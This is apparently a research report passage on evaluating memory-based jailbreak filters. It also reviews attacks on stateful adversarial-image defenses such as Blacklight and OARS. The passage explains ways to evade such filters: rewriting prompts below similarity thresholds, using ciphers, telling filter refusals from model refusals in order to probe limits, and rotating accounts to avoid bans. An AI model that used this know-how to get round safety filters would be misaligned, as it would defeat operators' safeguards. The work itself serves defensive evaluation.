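These results apply only partly to jailbreaks. The cache defense can compare a suspicious answer with an honest answer to the same question, but a jailbreak filter has no such reference. Jailbreakers can also shape the reply, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks collected in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. The two conditions can therefore conflict, but only tests with real rewrites can show how often.

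### How much of the space one record covers

A record blocks every prompt whose embedding lies within an angle θ of the record's embedding, where cos θ equals the threshold t. Cosine similarity ignores length, so you can picture all embeddings as points on the surface of a sphere. At t = 0.85, θ is about 31.8°. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, so one record blocks 63.6° out of 360°, and six evenly spaced records cover everything.

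The number grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. The points at angle φ from a record form a smaller sphere of radius sin φ, so the share of the surface within θ of the record is

share = ∫₀^θ (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ ÷ ∫₀^π (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ

Substituting sin φ = sin θ · sin ψ turns the upper integral into (sin θ)^(d−1) times an integral that is at most half the lower one. For any θ up to 90°, then,

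share ≤ ½ (sin θ)^(d−1)

To cover the whole sphere, the shares of all the records must add up to at least 1, which takes at least 2 ÷ (sin θ)^(d−1) records. At t = 0.85, sin θ is about 0.527. The table gives the minimum number of records for t = 0.85 and for t = 0.60, the lower of the two thresholds Alanova and colleagues chose for English prompts.

| Dimensions | Records needed at t = 0.85 | Records needed at t = 0.60 |
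|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 640 | about 15 |
| 20 | about 390,000 | about 140 |
| 1,024 | more than 10^285 | more than 10^99 |

The number of stored attacks actually needed is higher, because the blocked regions overlap. Alanova and colleagues' store of 13,811 attacks could not come close to covering a 20-dimensional sphere at a threshold of 0.85.

That does not prove such a filter fails. No operator would want a filter that covered the whole sphere, because it would block every prompt, including harmless ones. Real texts also occupy only part of the sphere, and real attacks presumably occupy less.

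In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages with several encoders and estimated the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, although the encoders produced hundreds or thousands of numbers per text. No encoder scored above 0.45 on a scale where 1 means that embeddings spread evenly in all directions.

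Rewrites of a single text vary even less. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) had the language model GPT-2 write 3,000 variations of a medical text and embedded each one in 768 dimensions. About 15 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. An attacker who has a model reword a blocked prompt is doing something similar, so 10 and 20 are more realistic values of d than 1,024. But rewrites that vary in 15 directions can still all be close to the original. If every rewrite lies within 31.8° of it, a single record covers them all.

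Neither study used attacks. The calculation gives a defender three things to establish: that working attacks, including those by people who know about the filter, occupy a limited region; that every part of this region is close enough to some record; and that few harmless prompts fall within it.

The encoder and its instructions affect how much a filter's records of past attacks can cover. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that one encoder's embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of 16 when they instructed it to embed texts for clustering and 81 for search queries. With fewer dimensions, the same number of records can cover more, but the encoder may also place texts with different intentions closer together.

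### What a lower threshold costs

In the table above, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.60 cuts the minimum for 20 dimensions from about 390,000 records to about 140. A two-dimensional example shows the cost. Suppose the store holds one attack, at 0°, and three new prompts arrive:

| Prompt | Angle | Cosine similarity to the stored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question A | 35° | 0.82 |
| Rewritten attack | 45° | 0.71 |
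| Harmless question B | 60° | 0.50 |

At t = 0.85, the filter blocks everything within 31.8° of the record, so all three prompts pass. At t = 0.70, it blocks everything within 45.6°, which includes both the rewritten attack and question A. No threshold can block the attack without also blocking question A, because question A is closer to the record than the attack is.

The operator could instead leave the threshold at 0.85 and store the rewritten attack. The new record blocks everything from 13.2° to 76.8°, which includes both harmless questions. Raising the threshold to 0.99 shrinks each blocked region to 8.1° on either side of its record, and both questions pass again. But the attacker then has to move only 9°, to 54°, to get through.

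If a harmless prompt scores at least as high as an attack, every threshold that blocks the attack also blocks the harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule for semantic caches, and it applies directly to jailbreak filters. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes the same trade-off in caches, where a rule loose enough to match reworded questions also lets an attacker engineer false matches. Jailbreakers want to avoid a match rather than cause one, but they also exploit the gap between similar embeddings and similar meaning.

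A better way of comparing embeddings can't always close this gap. Let X stand for the full texts, Z for their embeddings and Y for the correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues write the information that the embeddings carry about the verdict as

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information about the verdict that the texts contain but the embeddings lose. For example, changing a few words can turn a safety question into a request for instructions. If the encoder maps both prompts to nearly the same point, comparing embeddings does little to tell them apart.

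Some designs avoid part of the trade-off. A filter with a database like Galinkin and Sablotny's can give each prompt the label of its nearest record, so it needs no threshold. If the database contains questions A and B and the rewritten attack, the filter blocks the attack and passes both questions. But an attack moved to 54° still gets through, because its nearest record is question B. Where a language model makes the final decision, it can use information in the text that the encoder lost.

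### Many tries, one success

Suppose that a rewrite passes the filter with probability 0.05, and that a rewrite that passes still works with probability 0.3. Both numbers are invented. One try succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and if tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − 0.015)^N

This comes to about 78% for 100 tries and 95% for 200. A filter that stops 19 rewrites out of 20 would score well in a static test but would only delay this attacker.

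The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. In practice, if the filter's stock refusal differs from the model's own refusals, the attacker can tell whether the filter or the model stopped a prompt. The attacker can then find a rewrite that passes the filter, keep whatever made it pass and vary the rest. If every later variation also passes, the attacker needs about 22 tries on average, instead of about 67 without feedback. An attacker with a copy of the filter can search for passing prompts offline and make only three or four tries on the real system.

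Two other factors limit the attacker. First, a filter with a fixed store always gives the same text the same verdict, and near-copies of a blocked prompt have nearly the same embedding, so a hundred small variations may amount to only a few separate tries. Second, goals differ in difficulty. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.03 for half of the goals and never succeeds for the other half. The average success probability per try is still 0.015, but the attack success rate (ASR) is 48% after 100 tries and can never exceed 50%.

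Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied such differences on two models with no memory-based filter. They assumed that each goal has its own chance of success per try and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N,

ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

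where C and α depend on the shape of the curve. The more goals that have very small chances of success, the smaller α is and the more slowly the remaining failures disappear. With equal chances, they would disappear exponentially.

The attacks still succeeded eventually on most requests. Feng and colleagues ran three attack methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, and after 1,000 tries per request the attack success rate was between 72% and 100%, depending on the method, the model and the grader. One method, which only changed letters and capitals at random, reached 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini by one grader's count. A simple projection from the first 100 tries, which treats any request that has not yet succeeded as permanently safe, predicted only 77.2%, while the beta model predicted 89.4%. An evaluator who stops early and uses the simple projection will underestimate what a patient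 attacker can do.

Which attack works better can also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Random changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but did better by the fifteenth.

Operators can limit the number of tries by banning accounts. With the invented probabilities above, if operators ban an account at its tenth blocked prompt, an attacker with one account has a 14.5% chance of succeeding before the ban. Ten accounts raise the chance to 79%, so how well bans work depends on how hard it is to get another account.

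### An attacker who chooses last

A static evaluation measures a jailbreak filter's average performance on past attacks, so it predicts future performance only if future attacks resemble past ones. But attackers can choose the method that the filter handles worst. Suppose that 90% of past jailbreaks used role play and 10% used ciphers, and that a filter catches every role-play prompt but no ciphers. On a fresh sample from the same sources, it misses 10% of attacks. Once attackers notice the gap and switch to ciphers, it misses all of them.

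The most common jailbreak methods are not always the most effective. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted jailbreak conversations by technique and found that role play was the most frequent ingredient of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences. Attacks based on impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of them, while automatic attacks appeared in only 51 but succeeded in 23.5%. A filter that stored past attacks in proportion to their use would hold many impersonation and fictional-scenario attacks but few automatic ones.

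Ciphers, by contrast, dominate the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of which came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. You would expect this difference if attackers move to whatever current defenses handle badly, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the researchers selected the jailbreaks for breadth.

An attacker doesn't need to know which past attacks a filter has stored to exploit the gaps between them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* describes an attack system that combines harmful requests and tactics collected from the public, and learns from results which combinations to try next. It did substantially better than combining them at random. The experiments targeted language models, but an attacker could use the same kind of learning to avoid prompts that a memory-based filter blocks.

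Matching against past attacks still gives some protection. People who copy jailbreaks from forums don't adapt, so the frequencies of past attacks predict their behaviour fairly well. Even a skilled attacker can switch only to methods that work on the model, so if the filter's store covers the easy methods, the attacker has to spend more effort.

### The reply that attackers have a finite repertoire

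There are too many possible attack prompts for a filter to store, but defenders can reply that these prompts rely on only a few tricks. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tricks, a memory that stores tricks instead of prompts could be small and still nearly complete.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) provides the main evidence that new attacks have familiar parts. Choi and colleagues, who built MEMBRANE around this idea, cite it for the finding that combining a few skills from earlier attacks can reconstruct attacks that were not in the analysis. This is a weaker result than detecting new attacks, because it is easier to describe an attack's parts when you already know that it is an attack.

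Existing catalogues of jailbreaks are also short. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Choi and colleagues list eight strategies, such as persuasion and splitting a request into pieces, plus a category for everything else.

MEMBRANE's results give the reply some direct support. Choi and colleagues withheld each of six attack methods in turn, filled the memory with examples of the other five and froze it. On HarmBench, the withheld method then had an attack success rate of 13% to 17% in four cases, 33% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 47% for PAP, all far below the rates with no guard. Most of the memory's benefit also came from a few examples. In the main test, filling the memory with 80 pairs of requests raised F1 by 32.6 points over an empty memory, and the first seven pairs supplied about 20 of those points.

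Protection was weaker for AI agents. On AgentHarm, 53% of AutoDAN-Turbo tasks and 74% of PAP tasks got past the guard when its memory had no examples of the method. The tests also covered only six published methods, a small sample of what attackers can do, and none of the attacks adapted to the guard.

The repertoire of attacks looks larger the more finely one divides it. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise and combine 47 published attack methods and invent new ones. They kept 65 of the resulting procedures and counted 364 different mechanisms in them. Of these, 340 occurred in only one procedure, which makes the repertoire look open-ended. But 53 of the 65 procedures shared at least one mechanism with a procedure developed by a different route. A filter that recognised only the 24 mechanisms found in more than one procedure would therefore recognise part of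 at least those 53.

The same experiment shows why a store of prompts goes out of date faster than a store of the ideas behind them. Revision improved 44 of the 47 published attacks and raised their average ASR from 18.8% to 47.3% on the four models used for development. The tests did not include a memory-based filter. Still, an attack that has stopped working in its published form may work again once revised, and a record of the old prompt may not match the new version.

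Recombination also produces a very large number of prompts. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) applied 912 strategies to 125 starting requests and obtained 114,000 jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues' 364 mechanisms can form about 66,000 pairs and eight million triples, although many would not make sense together. A filter's memory can stay small only if the filter detects each mechanism separately, whatever the attacker combines it with.

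No list of tactics has yet proved complete. *ATTCK-R* (2026) started an automated attacker with a set of tactics and let it add more while it attacked eight targets. Two of the eight most common tactics at the end were not in the original set. Judging by their names, both seem to build up context gradually, a strategy already on Choi and colleagues' list, so they may not have been new to the field.

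For a strategy-level memory to escape the argument, several things would have to be true:

- New strategies would have to appear rarely enough for the operator to add each one before it does much damage.
- The filter would have to recognise a strategy in unfamiliar wording and in combination with others, even when the attacker is trying to hide it. Where embeddings select the records, the right one would have to be among those selected, or the model would have to manage without it.
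- The filter would have to tell harmful uses of a strategy from harmless ones. Novelists use role play, and translators send text in every language.
- Hiding the strategy from the filter would have to stop it from working on the model.

If the last condition held, the first step of the argument would fail, because no prompt could both pass the filter and work. An attacker who removed every recognisable trick would be left with a plain harmful request, which a well-trained model refuses. The condition doesn't hold if the protected model can follow a disguised instruction that the filter can't recognise. This is most likely when the protected model is much more capable than the filter model, for instance when it can read a cipher that the filter model can't.

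## What happened when image classifiers used detectors and query memories

Researchers have studied adaptive attacks in much more depth for image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories. Some defenses for these classifiers store past inputs and reject new ones that are too similar, so they are the closest precedent for a jailbreak filter with a memory. Attackers who knew how these defenses worked got past most of them.

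### Adversarial images and the first detectors

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the classifier labels it a frog. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can make such an image using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The attacker follows the gradient in small steps until the label changes, and limits the total change so that the picture still looks the same.

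By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had mostly failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack on the classifier that didn't account for the detector, and six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

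One detector was a second neural network, trained to tell altered images from normal ones. On a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of altered images made without regard to it. To get around it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". Write Z(x)ᵢ for the classifier's raw score for digit i on image x, and D(x) for the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The combined function G gives these scores:

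G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each digit i

G(x) for "adversarial" = (D(x) + 1) × the largest Z(x)ᵢ

As long as the largest Z(x)ᵢ is positive, G scores "adversarial" highest when D(x) is positive and one of the digits highest when D(x) is negative. An image that G assigns to the wrong digit has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The attacker can find such an image by running an ordinary attack on G. This worked on every image and required only about 10% more alteration than without the detector.

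A jailbreaker must meet a similar pair of conditions. For images, attackers could follow the gradient of a single function that combined both conditions, so meeting both was hardly more difficult than meeting one.

### Defenses that survived their designers' own attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, but adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

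Some defenses, for example, round pixel values before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The attackers kept the rounding step when they computed the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation, such as leaving the image unchanged, when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack.

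After this, designers increasingly tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all thirteen defenses they examined, many of which had been tested this way. One defense kept only the strongest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. This made the network's output jump abruptly between nearby points, so the gradient at any single point was a poor guide for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the average change in output over many random nearby points. Their results show that a designer's failed attack on their own defense is weak evidence that the defense works, because the attack may have been a poor one. They chose the thirteen for their teaching value, so the results don't show that every defense of the time would have failed.

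None of the defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies compared inputs with stored attacks, so for memory-based filters the studies are mainly a warning about testing.

### A memory of the attacker's queries

Many classifiers run on a company's servers, so an attacker can send images and see the answers but can't compute gradients. The attacker can still estimate them by sending many slightly different versions of a picture and comparing the answers. An attack called NES does this by making small random changes to the picture. The Boundary attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking that the label stays wrong. Such attacks can take from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical.

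Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this repetition to build a defense. Two of them had shown how hard it is to recognise a single adversarial image, so the new detector tried to recognise the search for one. It stores each account's recent queries and compares every new query x with the 50 stored ones closest to it:

d(x) = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖) / 50

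ban the account if d(x) < δ

Here E is an encoder that turns each image into 256 numbers, and x₁ to x₅₀ are the 50 nearest stored queries. The designers trained E to give similar numbers to an image and its rotated, shifted or brightened versions. They set the threshold δ so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger the detector. The detector needs about 50 close matches to act, while a jailbreak filter using the basic blocking rule needs only one.

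An attacker can open a new account after each ban, so Chen and colleagues measured the defense by how many bans an attack incurred on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The Boundary and NES attacks both always succeeded eventually. On average, Boundary needed about 14,700 queries and incurred 288 bans, while NES needed about 325,000 queries and incurred 6,377. Both attacks incurred one ban for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible under a rule that needs 50 stored neighbours.

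They then attacked their own defense using what they called query blinding. The attacker changes each picture before sending it, for instance by brightening it at random, so that successive queries look less alike to the detector. The change should leave the classifier's answer roughly the same. Brightening combined with NES succeeded on 55% of images and led to 264 bans. The best version used a neural network trained to produce pictures whose pixels differed widely but whose label stayed the same. It succeeded on 76% of images with 97 bans. When the detector compared raw pixels instead of using its trained encoder, the same attack led to only 12 bans.

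Chen and colleagues concluded that an attacker could weaken the defense but not defeat it. They estimated that if the service kept each user's last 10,000 queries, avoiding detection on a single account would cost about $1,500 per adversarial image, compared with about $20 for an undefended classifier. They also considered an attacker who studies the bans to learn what the encoder treats as similar. Each ban would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information and lose the attacker an account, so they expected this approach to take thousands of accounts and judged it unlikely to work.

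The defense works by detecting repeated queries, so by design it misses an attack that needs only one. An attacker can train a substitute classifier, make an adversarial image for it offline and send only the finished image, which often fools the real classifier too.

### Rejecting the query instead of banning the account

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, objected that attackers can easily get new accounts. In one of their runs, an attacker who switched accounts after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries, enough to complete the attack. Their defense, also called Blacklight, keeps one query store for all users and rejects the suspicious query itself, whichever account sent it.

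Comparing every incoming picture with millions of stored ones would be slow, so Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It adds secret random numbers to the pixel values and rounds the results coarsely, which removes many tiny changes.
2. It lines up the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs, which overlap.
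3. It puts each run through a one-way hash function. This produces a number that changes completely if the run changes at all, and from which an attacker can't feasibly work out the run.
4. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint, and rejects the picture if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks against Blacklight on four image-classification tasks. All eight had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on every task, even when the attacker kept going for up to 100,000 queries. Blacklight rejected fewer than 0.1% of harmless pictures from the four test sets. On ordinary Flickr photographs, the rejection rate varied by subject and reached about 1% for snails.

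PIHA, a 2023 defense, also has a global store and rejects queries, but it uses a different fingerprint. It smooths the image, converts its colours and hashes the local patterns of light and dark in each small block.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that Blacklight withstood most query blinding. They blinded the queries by rotating each picture by up to 10 degrees and shifting and zooming it by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, five of six attacks then succeeded on at most 1% of images. The sixth, Square, succeeded on 33%, but its successes took only two queries on average, so there was hardly any search to detect.

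Blacklight could resist the other attacks without catching every blinded query. Changing a query enough to avoid a match also made the classifier's answers less precise, so attacks that evaded the detector tended not to get closer to an adversarial image. Jailbreakers can face the same conflict between passing the defense and making the attack work.

### How OARS learned from rejections

Query blinding chooses the size of its changes without regard to the defense, so they may be too small to avoid a match or larger than necessary. Feng and colleagues' method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), measures the right size by using each rejection to learn what the defense flags as too similar. Chen and colleagues had judged such learning too slow when the attacker lost an account with each rejection. It is much easier against a defense that rejects single queries, because the attacker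 learns whether each query was accepted and keeps the account.

OARS extends existing attacks and has two stages. In the first, the attacker sends versions of a picture that differ from it by various amounts and notes how often the defense rejects them. Suppose a defense rejects any picture that differs from an earlier one by less than 3 units. The attacker tries a change of 4 units, which passes, then 2, which the defense rejects, then 3, which passes. Halving the gap a few more times would locate the limit precisely. In the second stage, the attacker runs the usual attack with changes just above the limit, and replaces any query that the defense still rejects with one that has a different change of the same size.

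The attacker wants the smallest change that passes because nearby images show most accurately how the classifier responds. The method doesn't require knowing which defense, if any, is running.

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and ran each on 100 images per set-up, with at most 100,000 queries per image. Besides CIFAR-10, they used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CelebaHQ, which contains celebrity faces. An attack succeeded if it changed the label while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. The first three columns of results show the most successful of the six attacks, and the last column shows the least successful.

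| Images and defense | Best unmodified attack | Best with query blinding | Best with OARS (average queries) | Worst with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 0% | 33% | 99% (1,540) | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, PIHA | 29% | 35% | 99% (191) | 67% |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 0% | 25% | 100% (10,551) | 38% |
| ImageNet, PIHA | 28% | 22% | 100% (1,892) | 46% |
| CelebaHQ, Blacklight | 0% | 14% | 100% (7,719) | 73% |
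| CelebaHQ, PIHA | 39% | 0% | 100% (175) | 70% |

Feng and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% for the best attack on each defense. This is the right figure for judging security because an attacker can choose the best attack, but some attacks benefited less than others. On ImageNet, three of the six attacks still failed on at least half of the images protected by Blacklight.

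Both stages mattered for the attacks that estimate gradients. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NES never succeeded when it only replaced rejected queries, but it succeeded on 99% of images once it had also measured the limit. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 with OARS against Blacklight. At the prices of commercial services, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, on ImageNet, they cost about $18.

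Tightening the defense did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected images less similar to earlier ones, the share of harmless images rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images. OARS measured the new limit and spread its queries further apart. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attack success rates were still 63% to 95%.

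Feng and colleagues didn't need OARS to beat the older detector that bans accounts. They ran the ordinary attacks across several accounts and succeeded on 98% to 100% of images, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts depending on the attack. Square averaged 2, partly because newer attacks take far fewer queries than those of 2019.

One preliminary experiment used text. TextFooler is an attack that swaps words for synonyms to fool a text classifier. Blacklight reduced its success rate from 100% to 0% by comparing the embeddings of texts. Feng and colleagues then modified the attack to insert and remove words and spaces, using the rejections to adjust how many characters it changed. This version succeeded 78% of the time and altered 20% of the words on average. This experiment is the closest of the group to an attack on a jailbreak filter, but the target was a classifier with a small set of labels,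 and a jailbreak might stop working if a fifth of its words were changed.

### Replies to OARS

OARS keeps each query just far enough from the earlier ones, but the queries still cluster around one picture. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defense that judges the whole series. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different, and adds up the similarities along the links. If a defense rejected queries at a similarity of 0.5 and an attacker kept every query at 0.3, no single query would trigger it. But a chain of 100 linked queries would total about 30, while harmless queries mostly remain unlinked. A statistical test picks out unusually high totals, and a neural network then checks whether the pattern of links looks like an attack.

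OARS succeeded on an average of 4.08% of images against this defense, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. In one run on ImageNet, the attack gave up after 614 queries, although none was similar enough to an earlier query to be rejected on its own. The highest success rates against the defense were 20% for Square and 18% for another attack, both on CIFAR-10. These attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, while the defense needs a cluster of more than 15 queries before it can make a judgment.

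The average for Blacklight and PIHA includes 36 figures for the three image sets in the table above, all identical to those of Feng and colleagues. They probably come from the earlier experiment, so the comparison may not be on the same images. More importantly, OARS was designed to beat defenses that judge each query on its own. *Query Provenance Analysis* argues that spreading queries further apart would make the attacks fail, and that waiting for the store to reset would take an average of 333 days per image. The paper does not test an attack designed to break up the links between queries, for example by mixing in pictures that connect the attacker's queries to harmless ones.

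The other reply is to match more strictly. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) first shows another weakness in Blacklight. Changing one pixel in each run of values changes nearly all the hashes but barely changes the picture, so an attacker can avoid matches with little probing. Like a jailbreak filter's encoder, Blacklight's fingerprint is only a quick substitute for the similarity its designers care about, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

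Their own defense rounds pixel values more coarsely than Blacklight does and adds randomness to the rounding. This would normally cause it to reject many harmless pictures, such as successive stills from a security camera. The defense therefore runs a second check on matches, looking for a trend in the classifier's scores over time, since an attack pushes the scores in a particular direction and ordinary camera footage shouldn't.

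Lee and colleagues tested the matching stage alone against two attacks that used OARS, on 20 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries, and avoiding a match took roughly twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight. They argue that this much noise, which they call substantial, defeats the purpose of an adversarial image, but they did not test whether people notice it.

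The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they appear. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail on all 20 images about one time in twenty. The attacks also seem to have been weaker than the original ones, or set up differently. In the same tests, they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Because these attacks failed against a defense already known to be breakable, their failure against the new defense doesn't show that it is stronger.

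### Where the comparison with jailbreak filters breaks down

A stateful image defense stores recent queries and detects attackers because they send similar queries repeatedly. Blacklight stores everyone's queries, but an attack's queries normally match earlier ones from the same attack. A jailbreak filter stores attacks that other people made, perhaps months before. This difference helps the defender in some ways and the attacker in others.

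The jailbreak filter can block an attacker's first attempt if someone has used the same attack before, but a stateful defense needs at least one earlier, similar query from the attacker for comparison.

On the other hand, a jailbreaker who gets one prompt past a filter with a fixed store can resend it as often as needed and try small variations without making later ones more suspicious. An attacker using OARS has to keep every query different enough from all the earlier ones until the attack is finished. The jailbreaker's main difficulty comes at the start, because the stored attacks are usually secret, whereas the image attacker knows exactly which pictures to avoid. One way to find a starting point would be to send a well-known jailbreak and see whether the filter blocks it.

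Image attackers and jailbreakers also face different constraints. An adversarial image must stay close to a particular original, which is why finding one takes so many similar queries. A jailbreak can take any form that works, and finding one may need only a few tries. But an image attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. Success rates and query counts from image attacks therefore can't predict the figures for jailbreak filters.

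OARS's method of obtaining information could still work against jailbreak filters. If an attacker can tell the filter's refusals from the model's own, each query also reveals whether the filter blocked it, and the attacker can use this to learn how much rewriting is enough. If the filter also stores the prompts it blocks, its memory will include the current attacker's failed attempts, making it partly a stateful defense. It could then link a series of rewrites to one another even when each is far from every older attack.

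## Fixing the claim, the attacker and the score before testing

Many designers of image defenses tested them only with attacks that were too weak or that ignored the defense, and attackers later broke those defenses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out rules for avoiding this mistake. Most of the rules apply to jailbreak filters unchanged, but a few make sense only for images and need a replacement. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their checklist mechanically, since a useless defense could satisfy every item.

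### Rules that carry over from image defenses

A test needs a claim that an experiment could prove false. For example, the claim could be that an attacker who knows the design and sends at most 300 prompts per goal gets a harmful answer for at most 10% of goals, while the system refuses at most 2% of ordinary harmless prompts. "Our filter stops jailbreaks" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is attacking, how hard they try or how often they may succeed.

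Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It also limits which attacks a tester can count as refuting a defense's claim. If the claim is that a filter withstands 300 attempts, a jailbreak that works on the 5,000th is worth reporting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after the cryptographer who stated it in 1883. Under this principle, a defense can rely on small secrets, such as an encryption key, but not on a secret design.

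An attacker's knowledge of the design matters only if the attacker uses it, so the evaluator has to work out what could defeat this particular filter and then try it. For the basic blocking rule, that means looking for rewrites with a lower similarity score. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who are unaware of the defense. Such a test can still expose a failure, but it is the easiest one for a defense to pass. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses that act on the prompt, ran a test of this kind, using publicly available jailbreaks and stating that its attacker did not adapt.

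The attack should run against the whole system, and an attempt should count as a success only if a harmful answer reaches the user. It helps to log which part stopped each prompt. For example, if the filter passed 80% of an attacker's rewrites and the model refused nearly all of those, the low attack success rate (ASR) is due to the model.

Attackers need enough time and computing power too. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the length of an attack to see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack stopped too early. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. For a filter, it makes sense to treat computing power separately from prompts sent to the live system. The operator can limit only the prompts, so the claim needs a limit only on prompts.

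Finally, designers should release their code. Carlini and colleagues mention that the team that examined the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. A memory-based filter's verdicts also depend on its attack store, so testers need that as well as the code. RAD's designers published their store. An operator who won't publish one can give testers private access, and can at least publish the encoder's version, the threshold, and the store's size, sources and date.

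### Rules that need changing for text

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, explains why language models don't fit the older rules. One reason is that text attacks have no size limit, while a typical image test lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Evaluators plot an image attack's success rate against the size of the change, but for jailbreaks the number of tries is a better horizontal axis.

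Removing the size limit also tests the attack itself. An image attack with no limit must eventually succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the whole picture, so one that doesn't has a bug. This test doesn't work for text, because a model might refuse a request in every form. But Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the system without its defense, which can be done for text. If an attack fails even with the filter off, its failure with the filter on is not evidence that the filter works.

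Some limit on the prompt is still necessary. Rando and colleagues give the example of an attacker who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The evaluator can rule this out by requiring the answer to contain harmful help that was not in the prompt.

Someone also has to judge whether an attack on a text model succeeded. An image classifier either gives the wrong label or doesn't, but people without the relevant expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether faulty instructions count as a success. They do if the test measures whether the model tried to comply, but not if it measures whether the attacker gained anything useful.

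The test also needs human attackers. Programs that follow the gradient find adversarial images far better than people can, but Rando and colleagues report that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst text prompts. Automated attackers may have caught up since then, as the models that run them have improved, but checking this requires a test that includes people.

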